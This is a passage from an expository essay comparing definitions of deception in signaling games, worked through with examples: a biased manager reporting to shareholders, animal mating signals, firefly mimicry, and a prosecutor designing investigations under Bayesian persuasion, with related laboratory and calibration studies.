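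Simple learning programs behave in a similar way. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) examines Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of each choice's payoff and usually picks the choice with the highest estimate. It proves that if two such programs settle down in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with finitely many states, they play something very close to an equilibrium. They can't sustain equilibria that need finely tuned mixing between equally good messages, so they probably wouldn't keep up the uneven division of signals in Fallis and Lewis's example of deception at equilibrium. This limit doesn't rule out interval reports, which need no mixing.

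### The same report in other words

Crawford and Sobel's model does not determine which words the manager uses. Sobel shows that if the sender swaps the labels of its messages and the receiver swaps its interpretations to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same outcome. So in one equilibrium the manager always tells the truth, saying either "between 0 and 0.3" or "between 0.3 and 1". In another she always lies, saying "the right amount is 0.9" whenever it is below 0.3 and "the right amount is 0.1" whenever it is above. Shareholders who know the code invest 0.15 when they hear 0.9 and 0.65 when they hear 0.1.

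Every informative equilibrium of the model can take both forms. None of them has the manager always telling the whole truth, since that would require a separate report for each amount.

If deception required literal falsehood, the lying manager would deceive the shareholders and the truthful one wouldn't, even though the shareholders form the same beliefs and make the same investments in both cases. Literal meaning matters when some listeners take words at face value, but when all of them know the code, it only identifies which code they use.

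However, some codes are more likely than others. Suppose the manager grades the firm's prospects from 1 to 10 and begins by honestly giving a 1 to amounts below 0.1, a 2 to amounts between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Shareholders who believe her raise their estimate by 0.1 for each extra grade, so she gains by adding one to every grade below 10. Grade 1 falls out of use, and 10 now covers everything above 0.8. Once the shareholders allow for this, she gains by adding one again.

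Gordon and colleagues' result implies that this process ends with only the top two grades in use. The manager gives a 9 to amounts below 0.3 and a 10 to the rest. Kartik and Sobel (2010) predicted the same inflation in an earlier paper with the same title, and Sobel writes of their result that "no one is fooled, but for strategic reasons, no agent reports honestly."

Sobel mentions the term "puffery" for inflated claims that the audience fully expects and discounts, such as a seller's praise for a product. Unlike readers of the inflated letters of reference, the shareholders can't work out the exact amount from a report of 10. They lose this information because the manager is biased, not because the scale has a top. At this bias, no wording can support more than two reports, and the shareholders would lose just as much if she worded her reports truthfully.

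### When the report makes things worse

The two reports help the shareholders on average, but not every time. Suppose the right amount is 0.35. The manager says "high" and the shareholders invest 0.65, 0.3 too much. If she had said "low", they would have invested 0.15, only 0.2 too little. "Low" would have served them better for every amount between 0.3 and 0.4.

Sobel calls such messages damaging. The shareholders know that this will happen, but they can prevent it only by ignoring the manager completely. Because they prefer an informative equilibrium to babbling, they are better off when she can send damaging messages.

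The shareholders would also be better off with no report in more than a quarter of cases. They would then invest 0.5, which is closer than 0.65 to the right amount when the right amount is between 0.3 and 0.575. The gains in other cases outweigh these losses, mainly because the low report stops the shareholders from investing 0.5 in a firm that should get much less.

When the amount is between 0.3 and 0.475, the manager too would prefer an investment of 0.5 to one of 0.65. She can't get it by adding a third report, "medium". If that report led to an investment of 0.5, managers with amounts from 0.225 to 0.475 would all use it, and shareholders would learn to invest only 0.35 in response. No equilibrium with three reports exists at this bias.

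By the logarithmic score, the shareholders' beliefs never become less accurate. The high report rules out every amount below 0.3 and makes each remaining amount, including the true one, about 1.4 times as probable. It works like the empty cup in the shell game. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, the manager is keeping the shareholders "in the dark" (a phrase they take from the philosopher Thomas Carson) but not misleading them.

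But amounts, unlike cups, have an order, so an estimate can miss by a little or a lot. When the right amount is 0.35, the high report rules out amounts a little lower than that and raises the probability of amounts as high as 1. The shareholders' best estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.65, further from the right amount.

The report can also make beliefs less accurate by other measures that take distance into account. The continuous ranked probability score, a standard way to grade forecasts of quantities, compares the whole distribution with the true value and penalizes distant errors more than near ones. This score gets worse after the high report for amounts between 0.3 and about 0.52.

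So Fallis and Lewis's principle that eliminating a false possibility is always progress fails if we count distance from the truth. They could reply that distance affects the shareholders' money rather than the accuracy of their beliefs. This is hard to accept for quantities. If the temperature is 21 degrees, someone who is sure that it is 20 is more accurate than someone who is sure that it is 35, even if the difference has no practical effect on either of them.

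Sobel suggests, but doesn't develop, a definition of deception that takes into account the distance between states. Under such a definition, a belief split between the two states next to the true one would be closer to the truth than a belief split between states two steps away. A true report could then mislead more than a false one. When the right amount is 0.35, the true report "between 0.3 and 1" leaves the shareholders with a worse estimate and a worse ranked probability score than the false report "between 0 and 0.3" would.

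### Could the manager have been clearer?

Sobel's actual definition treats all false states alike and compares a report only with the others available. When the right amount is 0.35, the manager's only other report is "low", after which the shareholders would rule out 0.35. Her report of "high" is therefore not deceptive. Sobel proves that any outcome of Crawford and Sobel's model can arise without deception in his sense. In the proof, the receiver treats every unused message like one of the used ones, so no message could convey more than the sender already does.

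Whether a report counts as deception can depend on how the receiver would interpret messages that are never sent, even if the outcome stays the same. Suppose the shareholders would take the word "terrible" to mean an amount below 0.1 and would invest 0.05. The manager never says it, since even in the worst states she likes an investment of 0.15 at least as much as one of 0.05. But the shareholders would have learned more from "terrible" than from "low", so by Sobel's definition she deceives them whenever she says "low" about an amount below 0.1.

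This kind of deception is possible in the equilibria that economists find most plausible. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes discarding any equilibrium in which a sender in the lowest state would rather reveal it. Babbling fails this test at a bias of 0.1. A manager whose amount is 0 wants an investment of 0.1, so she prefers the 0 she would get by revealing the truth to the 0.5 she gets from babbling. The equilibrium with two reports passes, because she prefers the 0.15 she gets there to 0. Sobel points out that this same preference allows her to conceal a very low amount when she has a clearer message.

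It is odd that whether a vague report counts as deception depends on a message nobody sends. Comparing the report with other messages makes more sense when the sender could prove what it knows. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) distinguishes cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. By Sobel's definition, a manager who could publish audited accounts but instead says "between 0.3 and 1" deceives the shareholders. Saying the same thing without such proof isn't deception, because the shareholders wouldn't believe anything more precise.

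According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission also accepts that omitting information can be deceptive. Its guidelines require that the practice mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and materially affect that consumer. Sobel's definition of deception does not require a material effect.

Shea and colleagues use a different baseline, the average payoff without signals, to distinguish withholding from deception. They called the beach signal strategic withholding partly because the male always does better than this baseline, and because the beach suits both kinds of female reasonably well. On their account, a signal's functional content is the set of states in which the response to it makes both sides do better than their baselines. A signal deceives when this content is false and the response benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

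Their account makes a stronger case for deception against the manager than against the females. Without reports, the shareholders lose 0.083 on average and the manager loses 0.093. After the high report, both do better than that only if the right amount is between about 0.36 and 0.86, so on their account the report means that the right amount is in this range. If the right amount is 0.32, this is false, and the shareholders lose 0.109 while the manager loses only 0.053. She does better than her average without reports and they do worse than theirs, so the report meets all the conditions for deception.

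By the same calculation, the high report is false when the right amount is 0.95, although 0.95 is certainly high. This looks like a flaw in the definition, which Shea and colleagues present as provisional. Still, it shows that a vague signal isn't automatically "strategic withholding" just because the beach signal is.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test of the manager's reports | Amounts for which a report counts as deceptive |
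|---|---|
| False by the accepted meaning of the words | None or all, depending on the wording |
| Lowers the probability of the true state | None |
| Moves the best estimate further from the truth than no report would | 0.3 to 0.575 |
| Leads to a worse investment than the other report would | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Less informative than another available message (Sobel) | None, if the shareholders read unused messages like used ones |
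| False functional content, with a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver (Shea and colleagues) | 0.3 to 0.36 |
| Raises the probability of a false state, with a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver compared with full disclosure (Skyrms) | 0 to 0.15 and 0.45 to 0.65 |

Whether a report leads to a worse investment is, by itself, a poor test of deception. When the right amount is 0.35, the high report leaves both the shareholders and the manager worse off than no report would. Skyrms's test also includes cases that hardly seem deceptive. When the right amount is 0.1, the low report leads to an investment of 0.15, which is far closer to the right amount than the 0.5 that the shareholders would have chosen without a report.

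An amount of exactly 0.5 is the clearest candidate for deception. The shareholders would invest 0.5 either without a report or with full disclosure. When the manager reports "high", they invest 0.65 instead. She wanted 0.6, so her loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, while theirs rises from 0 to 0.0225. Her report makes their correct estimate wrong and worsens their ranked probability score.

This meets the biologists' standard for deception, as long as the measure of accuracy takes into account distance from the truth. The manager also strictly prefers the misleading report to the only other one, whereas the female who sends signal 1 in Fallis and Lewis's example would do equally well without it. The case is consistent with the earlier proof that signals at a strict equilibrium never lower the probability of the true state, since the report raises the probability of 0.5, the true amount, along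 with every other amount above 0.3. The shareholders end up further from the truth because the report rules out only amounts that are too low.

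## Does deception require departing from how a signal is normally used?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, every manager who sees a given figure sends the same report, and the shareholders have adapted to this. Some philosophers would say that this alone means the manager isn't deceiving them. On their view, a false alarm works only because most alarms are genuine, so a deceiver has to depart from the use that gives the signal its value. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Gregory McWhirter have each based a definition of deception on this idea.

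### Uses that would wreck the signal

Godfrey-Smith proposed his version in a 2011 review of Skyrms's *Signals*. He calls uses of a signal maintaining if they "contribute to stabilization of the sender-receiver configuration", as Fallis and Lewis quote him. He considers non-maintaining uses, which would undermine the configuration if they became more common, to be deceptive.

Fallis and Lewis build a test from this. Suppose senders sometimes use a signal in a particular state. That use is non-maintaining if, as it became more frequent, the receiver would at some point do better with a response other than its current one.

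The test works well on the hybrid equilibrium. Any rise in bluffing there would lead receivers to reject everyone, so bluffing is non-maintaining. The test also works for poker, where an opponent would call every bet if the bettor bluffed with more than half of her losing hands.

Fallis and Lewis's example of deception at equilibrium is a harder case for the test that treats non-maintaining uses of a signal as deceptive. In the example, males go to the beach after both signal 1 and signal 2. Amphibious females send the misleading signal 1 two times in nine, but males would keep going to the beach even if those females always sent it. Signal 2 is informative when an amphibious female sends it, but if amphibious females sent it more than eight times in nine, more than 80% of the females sending it would be amphibious, and males would do better going to the water. Under this test, the informative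 use is deceptive and the misleading use is not, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that being non-maintaining is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception.

They describe the male who switches to the water as no longer listening, since he would go there without any signal. But he is listening more closely than before. By then signal 1 comes almost entirely from terrestrial females, so he goes to dry land after it, and he now treats differently two kinds of female that he used to treat alike. It is the females' access to the beach that collapses. Taken literally, Godfrey-Smith's phrase covers this case, because the arrangement does break up, but when an arrangement rests on concealment, honesty is what threatens it.

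### When the use is already as common as it can be

The test also can't classify any signal use as non-maintaining at a strict equilibrium, because senders there never mix, and a sender who always uses a signal can't use it more often. The cheaters in the earlier example, low-quality senders whose signals reduce their fitness only slightly, signal every time. So do *Photuris* females in the models of firefly mimicry.

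One repair is to imagine that the state becomes more common. If mating is worth 1 to a male firefly and being eaten costs him 2, he gains on average by approaching flashes when mates are at 15% of places and predators at 5%. If predators are at more than 7.5% of places and mates still at 15%, he does better to ignore flashes. Likewise, receivers would stop accepting every signaler once cheaters outnumbered high-quality senders.

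But this version also counts both uses of the beach signal as deceptive. If either kind of female became more than four times as common as the other, males would leave the beach for the place that suits the common kind. Every signal that leads to a compromise is vulnerable in this way, so the repaired test can't distinguish a deceiver from a partner in an ordinary compromise.

Godfrey-Smith's later work with Shea and Cao keeps the idea of stabilization and drops the thought experiment about frequency. On their account of functional content, the signal in the cheaters' game means "high quality", so a cheater's signal is false however often cheaters send it. They also distinguish deception from attempted deception, so a low-quality male that gives the high-quality signal and is turned away has only tried to deceive.

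### Can a lie become the norm?

Overuse does not always drive receivers away. Fallis and Lewis describe a game with equal numbers of aquatic, terrestrial and amphibious females. Each kind has one mating place that is best for both sexes, where the female and the male get 10 each. An amphibious female can also mate at the terrestrial females' place, where she gets 5 and the male gets nothing. If a terrestrial or amphibious female is taken to the aquatic females' place, she and the male get 2 each. In every other mismatch, both get nothing.

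At first the females have only two signals. Terrestrial females use signal 1, and aquatic and amphibious females share signal 2. Males respond to signal 2 by going to the aquatic females' place, where their average payoff is 6, compared with 5 at the amphibious females' place. An amphibious female therefore gets 2 if she honestly sends signal 2 but would get 5 if she sent signal 1 and passed for terrestrial, so the use of signal 1 spreads among amphibious females.

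When amphibious females use signal 1 two times in seven, the signal lowers the probability that its sender is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. This misleads males and benefits the sender, so selection favors more of it, although the population is not yet at equilibrium. Males never have a reason to change their response, because even when every amphibious female uses signal 1, going to the terrestrial females' place gives them an average payoff of 5, and no other place gives more. At that point, their average payoff over all encounters has fallen from 7.3 to 6.7.

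The signal does stop misleading males, because the lie becomes its ordinary use. Once more than half of amphibious females send signal 1, it no longer lowers the probability that a female is amphibious. When they all send it, it means "terrestrial or amphibious", and the males are again like the person who has seen one empty cup.

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, presented counterexamples to Godfrey-Smith: games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. Martínez took a use to be non-maintaining if the receiver would start responding to all signals alike once the sender always sent that signal in that state. Fallis and Lewis object that this criterion is too narrow. They argue that in one of Martínez's games, the receiver would not respond to all signals alike but would still abandon his old response to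 the signal, so the use is non-maintaining.

The two sides mean different things by "undermine". Martínez asks whether the receiver still gets information, and Fallis and Lewis ask whether the receiver would change what he does. Martínez is right on the first question, at least by Skyrms's definition of deception. Every signal in the game with two lakes is deceptive by that definition, and males still learn which lake to visit.

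Bluffing can be very common and still be non-maintaining. If only 10% of senders in the hybrid game are high-quality and a receiver loses just 1/8 by accepting a low-quality one, eight in nine low-quality senders bluff at equilibrium, so 80% of all encounters contain a bluff. Bluffing is still non-maintaining because any further increase in it would make receivers reject everyone. Each bluff also misleads the receiver very little, lowering the probability they assign to the sender being low-quality from 90% to 89%.

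### Diverging from the average

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, located deception in the difference between one sender and the rest. The receiver knows how senders on average use a signal but not how this particular sender uses it. Fallis and Lewis give his two conditions for a sender $G$ to misuse signal $M$ in state $s$:

$$P(s\mid M\text{ from }G) > P(s\mid M\text{ from the population})$$

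$$P(s'\mid M\text{ from the population}) > P(s'\mid M\text{ from }G)\quad\text{for some }s'\neq s$$

The receiver gives the true state less probability, and some false state more, than he would if he knew whom he was dealing with. The second condition follows from the first because probabilities add up to one. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) say in *Deception* that McWhirter kept Skyrms's other requirements, that the sender benefits and the receiver loses.

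In a simple case, a predator is near on 20% of occasions. Nine animals in ten give an alarm call only when they see it, and the tenth calls on every occasion, to scare others away from food. Every 100 occasions then produce 20 genuine calls and 8 false ones, so after a call the listeners put the probability of no predator at 8/28, or about 29%. If they knew the caller was the one that always calls, they would put it at 80%. That animal's false alarms misuse the call and gain it food at the others' expense.

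These conditions also count honest callers as misusing the call. When an honest caller sees a predator and calls, listeners are only 71% sure there is a predator, but they would be certain if they knew who was calling. The population's probability is an average over its senders, weighted by how often each one sends the signal, so whenever senders differ, some are above the average and count as misusing the signal. The payoff requirements therefore have to distinguish deceivers from honest callers. They do here, because an honest caller gains nothing from being doubted.

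Fallis and Lewis make a related objection using a sender who is more precise than the rest of her population. The others always give a signal in states 1 and 2 and give it half the time in state 3, so it moves the receiver's probabilities for the three states from one third each to 40%, 40% and 20%. This sender never gives it in state 3. When she gives it in state 1, she misuses it by both conditions, even though it makes the receiver more accurate and her own usage is more informative than anyone else's. Fallis and Lewis add that McWhirter's payoff requirements won't always rule out such cases, because he adopts Skyrms's loose standard of sender benefit.

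For example, suppose everyone in a large poker club bluffs with half of their losing hands, except one woman who never bluffs. When she bets on a winning hand, an opponent who knows only the club's habits thinks there is a one in three chance she is bluffing, and calls half the time. She averages $15 on those hands instead of the $10 she would get if he knew her hand, and he loses an average of $5 instead of nothing. She meets every condition for deception, but the other members' bluffs don't, because their habits match the club's closely enough. Counting her as deceptive makes some sense, since she profits from a false impression of how she plays, but a definition of deception should cover the bluffs as well.

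### One definition, two verdicts

If all senders follow the same strategy, each sender's probabilities equal the population's, so no one misuses a signal. Artiga and Paternotte quote McWhirter's statement that "no one is using a message in a misleading manner in a uniform population", because receivers have learned how its members use each message. Yet in McWhirter's dissertation, the same definition allows universal deception in equilibrium.

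Both can be true, because "universal" need not mean "uniform". Suppose there are only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers, with two signals and the payoffs of Skyrms's game. In one population, every female picks a signal at random. In another, half the females follow the rule "signal 1 if terrestrial, signal 2 if amphibious", and the other half follow the reverse rule.

| | Every female picks at random | Two opposite rules, half and half |
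|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sender of signal 1 is amphibious | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same chance for someone who knows her rule | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| Male's best response to either signal | Beach | Beach |
| Payoffs to female and male | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
| Signals that McWhirter's conditions count as deceptive | None | All |

In the second population, each female's signal would reveal her kind to anyone who knew her rule. Males don't know it, so she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get by disclosing her kind, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. Every signal is a misuse that benefits the sender and harms the receiver, and no female can get more than 10. If each of two lakes has its own pair of signals, the signals are also useful, so males keep listening and universal deception persists.

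McWhirter's definition allows universal deception only when senders differ from one another and no sender's behavior matches the population average. This is a strange sort of counterexample to Kant, who had in mind everyone acting on the same policy. If everyone follows the same lying policy, the definition also implies that nobody deceives, though for a different reason than Kant's.

The table also shows a problem with McWhirter's definition. The two populations produce the same signals, acts and payoffs, and no male could tell them apart without following individual females. Yet the definition implies that all the signaling in one population is deceptive and none of it is in the other. Fallis and Lewis's own mixed strategy can also take either form. If every female follows the same strategy, McWhirter's definition doesn't count signal 1 as misuse, and they take this as proof that deception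 doesn't require misuse. McWhirter could deny that signal 1 deceives anyone, as his remark about uniform populations suggests he would. The disagreement is then over whether a receiver who has learned the odds can be a victim, and the definition of misuse already presupposes an answer.

### Whose use counts as normal?

Applying the definition requires choosing a population to average over and identifying an individual sender's strategy. It is not obvious how to do either in the animals that motivated the definition.

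McWhirter's dissertation applies the concept of misuse to bluffing stomatopods, which threaten even when they are soft from molting. If every animal threatens both when strong and when soft, there is no misuse, because all of them use the signal the same way. If we count the animals that are soft this week as separate senders, each of their threats is a misuse, because their threats come only from soft animals, while threats in the whole population come from both strong and soft ones.

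Whether the beach signal is misused depends on the same choice. An amphibious female always signals as an amphibious female, so she misuses the signal every time if we identify her with her kind, but never if we identify her with the rule that all females share.

Whether a *Photuris* female misuses the flash depends on which population defines its normal use. In the earlier example, 25% of all female flashes come from predators, but every flash from a *Photuris* female does. She therefore misuses the flash relative to the two species together, though she uses it as other females of her own species do. Artiga and Paternotte note that McWhirter covers only signals exchanged within one population, which leaves out the standard example of animal deception.

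### What the trait was selected for

Artiga and Paternotte think that whether a signal is deceptive depends on why its use spread, which even a detailed snapshot of who uses which signal leaves out. Suppose a mutation suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing message. On McWhirter's definition, the mutants are deceivers from the first day, provided they gain and others lose. Artiga and Paternotte compare them to a group that has made a collective error, since the mutation has not spread because of its effect on receivers.

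Their own definition relies on function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they exist because ancestral hearts pumped blood. A state of an organism is deceptive if its function is to misinform a target or to keep the target from acquiring some piece of information, and if it does leave the target misinformed. Natural selection or an intention can supply the function. When a capuchin monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and calls, it misinforms its group, but misinforming is not why such calls exist. Misinforming may be the function of the calls capuchins make to clear others away from food.

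The definition does not include signals or payoffs, so it covers passionflowers that deter egg-laying butterflies by growing structures that resemble butterfly eggs, though these structures are not signals in any ordinary sense. It also covers white lies, including ones that harm the liar. Artiga and Paternotte concede that they know of no real animal that deceives to its own detriment or for its target's good, and they invent cases to show that such deception is possible. These cases are a weak basis for removing payoffs from the definition, because selection would produce a lie that harms the liar only if the liar's relatives gained from it, and biologists usually count that as a gain for the sender's genes.

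Artiga and Paternotte's reply to Godfrey-Smith is stronger. Even if deception undermines itself when it spreads, a deceptive trait can last long enough to acquire a function, since many adaptations are recent or confined to part of a population. Some male scorpion flies imitate females to get the insects that other males bring as courtship gifts, then offer those insects to real females. Not all males can be imitators, because some have to bring the gifts, but the imitation is plainly an adaptation. Artiga and Paternotte use Godfrey-Smith's own theory of function, which ties a trait's function to the effects that have maintained it in the recent past. On this theory, deception can be unstable, but instability isn't part of its definition.

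On this account, hybrid equilibria are the better candidates for deception, because whenever bluffing becomes too rare, it spreads again by misleading receivers. In Fallis and Lewis's example, by contrast, selection has never favored signal 1 over the honest signal 2. If the signals there have any function, it is concealment, which both serve equally well.

On Artiga and Paternotte's theory, present behavior alone can't show whether a signal is deceptive. Two populations could match in every strategy and payoff and differ in whether anyone deceives, because the same behavior arose by selection in one and by chance in the other. Artiga and Paternotte also leave the meaning of "misinformed" open on purpose. A well-adapted male firefly is misinformed by the mimic's flash under Skyrms's notion but not under Fallis and Lewis's standard of accuracy. Artiga and Paternotte's theory explains why a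 deceptive signal is no accident, which the sender's benefit was meant to explain, but it doesn't settle the dispute about what counts as misleading. *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception*, a 2023 paper, nevertheless calls the functional analysis the best current theory, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of manipulation.

### Nothing to depart from

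At a strict equilibrium, each sender has exactly one best strategy, so all senders follow it and act the same way in any given state. McWhirter's account of misuse requires senders who act differently in the same state, and Fallis and Lewis's version of Godfrey-Smith's test requires a signal that senders could use more often than they do. Neither is possible there, so both accounts exclude deception from every strict equilibrium, and therefore from every evolutionarily stable one, however the signals affect receivers. On these accounts, deceivers can exist only in populations that are still changing or at equilibria where strategies tie for best, which are at most neutrally stable.

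These definitions let us answer the question about evolutionary stability without considering payoffs, which is a reason to distrust the answer. Consider again the cheaters with low-cost signals. Low-quality senders who follow the rule "signal if signaling costs you little" are misusing the signal when the rule is new, but not once everyone has inherited it. Yet in both cases, a receiver who meets a cheater underestimates the chance of low quality, accepts, and loses by it. The only change is that receivers have learned how often this happens.

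Artiga and Paternotte's account and the one Godfrey-Smith developed with Shea and Cao can both count the cheaters as deceivers at a strict equilibrium, the first because misleading receivers is why the cheaters' signaling evolved, and the second because the signal is false when they send it. But the verdict then depends on something outside the current strategies, such as a history of selection or a payoff without signals that the population may never have experienced. Both accounts also give up McWhirter's attractive idea that a habit everyone shares and has learned to expect can't fool anyone. The calibration proof supports that idea for the average encounter, but the idea fails for an encounter with a cheater.

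## Can a sender mislead a receiver who knows exactly how the signals are produced?

Receivers in the games so far had to learn from experience how senders behave. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011), the receiver knows this from the start, because the sender publicly commits to a binding rule for producing signals before learning the state. The receiver then sees the signal and updates by Bayes' rule. Even so, the sender can often lead the receiver to an act that the receiver would not otherwise have chosen.

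### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. His payoff is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge's payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

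The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result. His best investigation produces the report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a false "guilty" report. The judge sees 60 "guilty" reports, half of them correct, and convicts all 60 defendants. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

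| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without a report. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Ignoring the report wouldn't help her, because she would then acquit 30 guilty people instead of convicting 30 innocent ones, and she counts those errors equally.

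The example still works without the tie. If the investigation reported 40% of innocent defendants as guilty instead of 43%, 58 of every 100 reports would be "guilty", and 52% of those would be right. The judge would then strictly prefer to convict on a "guilty" report, and would get 72 of 100 verdicts right.

The method works because the judge would acquit at a 30% probability of guilt anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing when her probability falls to zero for 40 of the defendants. Removing those 40 from the pool raises the share of guilty people among the rest to a half.

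### Right on average

Bayes' rule does limit what he can achieve. Weighted by how often each signal occurs, the receiver's probability for any state must average out to the prior:

$$\sum_M P(M)\,P(s\mid M)=P(s)$$

In the example, 60% of reports leave the judge's belief in guilt at 0.5 and 40% leave it at 0, for an average of 0.3. If more than 60% of reports left that belief at 0.5 or above, the average would exceed 0.3, so no investigation can get more than 60% of defendants convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the required average is the only limit, because for any collection of beliefs with that average, some rule produces it.

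Individual reports can still mislead the judge. For the 30 innocent defendants whom the investigation reports as guilty, her probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For the other 40 innocent defendants, it falls to zero. Her average over all 70 therefore falls from 0.3 to about 0.21, as the averaging proof for calibrated receivers requires.

Unlike the bluffers in the hybrid equilibrium, the prosecutor gains from every misleading report, since each false "guilty" turns an acquittal into a conviction. He doesn't have to be indifferent between the two reports, because the investigation randomizes between them and he cannot change the result when it clears someone.

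### What commitment does

Suppose the prosecutor could instead write whatever he liked after seeing the evidence. He would write "guilty" every time. The report would then carry no information, the judge's probability would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit everyone. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, give the general argument for a seller who always wants a sale. If some messages made the customer more likely to buy than others, the seller would send only the most persuasive ones. A customer who would not buy without information would then have no reason to buy after hearing them.

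The prosecutor's rule is therefore not an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game. In a population of prosecutors who could write whatever they liked, those who always wrote "guilty" would get more convictions than those who kept to the rule, and would spread until judges stopped listening. If the rule lasts, something outside the two strategies must be holding the prosecutor to it.

According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, a sender with this kind of commitment gains at least as much as it could in any other communication game with the same payoffs and prior. A prosecutor therefore could not get more than the 60 convictions through any form of talk, including in the equilibria of games with signaling costs.

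### What can stand in for commitment

*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes three ways real persuasion can fall short of the model. The designer may be uncertain about the situation, the receiver may be unable to see the rule, or the rule may not be fully enforced. Real institutions can still come close to the model.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will disclose the evidence against the accused anyway. A school can fix a coarse grading policy before it sees any student's work, and a drug company has to register a trial's design before enrolling patients. *Information Bargaining* (2025) also lists reputation in repeated games as a possible source of commitment.

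Registering a clinical trial commits a company only for that trial. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that commits to one public experiment but can then run others in private and publish only the results it likes. They mention Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

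In one example, the sender's payoff is the receiver's action, which can be 0, 2 or 3. The receiver chooses 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 otherwise. If the prior is 1/6, the sender's best public experiment raises the receiver's probability to exactly 1/3 half of the time and lowers it to 0 otherwise. But at 1/3, the sender would like to run a second test that reveals the state, and publish the result only if it is good. If the receiver suspects this, they treat the absence of a published result as evidence of a bad state, so their probability falls below 1/3 and they choose 0.

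Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases, if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many private tests the sender can run, the sender always does worse than it would with full commitment. If the receiver knows the maximum number, the sender can avoid this loss by running that many pointless tests and publishing them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

The prosecutor gains nothing from further tests, because the judge already convicts when the probability of guilt is 0.5, and no evidence can change her mind when it is zero. A rule that leads the receiver to choose the sender's favorite act is therefore easier to sustain than one that moves the receiver only part of the way toward it.

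Selective publication can even produce the same result as commitment. In a construction from *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs as many copies of a test as it can and discloses only the most favorable result, and the receiver allows for this. Suppose everyone knows that the prosecutor can run exactly two tests, each of which always detects guilt but wrongly indicates it for 24% of innocent defendants. At least one test then comes out "guilty" for 3 in 7 innocent defendants. If the judge is suspicious enough of results from any other kind of test, the prosecutor reports one "guilty" result whenever he has one and gets his 60 convictions.

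### Paying for inaccurate claims

Guo and Shmaya replace commitment with a penalty. Their sender attaches a probability to each claim, as the real-estate site Redfin does when it says that a "hot home" has at least a 70% chance of getting an accepted offer within two weeks. The customer sees the claim but not the algorithm. If the stated probabilities don't match the true frequencies, the sender incurs a penalty that grows with the gap. The penalty represents damage to the sender's reputation.

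Such checks are feasible. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 hot homes in and around Chicago and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks, so Redfin's claim was miscalibrated.

The prosecutor tells the judge either that a defendant is certainly innocent or that the probability of guilt is 50%. If he moves one more innocent person into the 50% group, he gains a conviction, but the true share of guilty people in the group falls to 30 in 61. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 of a conviction per report for each percentage point of error. Over the 61 reports, it adds up to one conviction and cancels the gain, so he has no reason to cheat and the judge can safely convict everyone in the group.

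With half that penalty, the judge can convict only half of the group, because if he convicted more, the prosecutor would gain by adding innocent people to it. The prosecutor then gets 30 convictions, and with no penalty he gets none. Guo and Shmaya prove for a broad class of such games that the sender's best equilibrium payoff never falls as the penalty rises, because a penalty makes the sender's claims credible.

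High penalties have a different effect in Navin Kartik's model of lying costs, where the sender is penalized for misstating the state itself and ends up disclosing everything. High penalties for miscalibration lead instead to the prosecutor's rule, under which 30 innocent people are convicted. A regulator that checked only whether a sender's stated frequencies were accurate would enforce the form of persuasion that benefits the sender most.

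### How people use commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these ideas on 384 New York University undergraduates. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

The sender first announced a rule giving the probability of each message for each color. The sender then learned the color and could secretly revise the rule. The computer took the message from the announced rule with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the group, and otherwise from the revision. Senders could say anything in half of the groups, while in the other half they could withhold the color but not misreport it.

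Where senders could say anything, theory predicts that communication should fail if the announced rule applies less than half of the time. If it applies 80% of the time, senders should announce a rule that calls 3 in 8 blue balls red, and secretly always say "red" when the rule doesn't apply. Across both cases, half of the blue balls are called red, the same as under full commitment. The announced rule calls fewer blue balls red than the full-commitment rule does, to offset the cheating that everyone expects.

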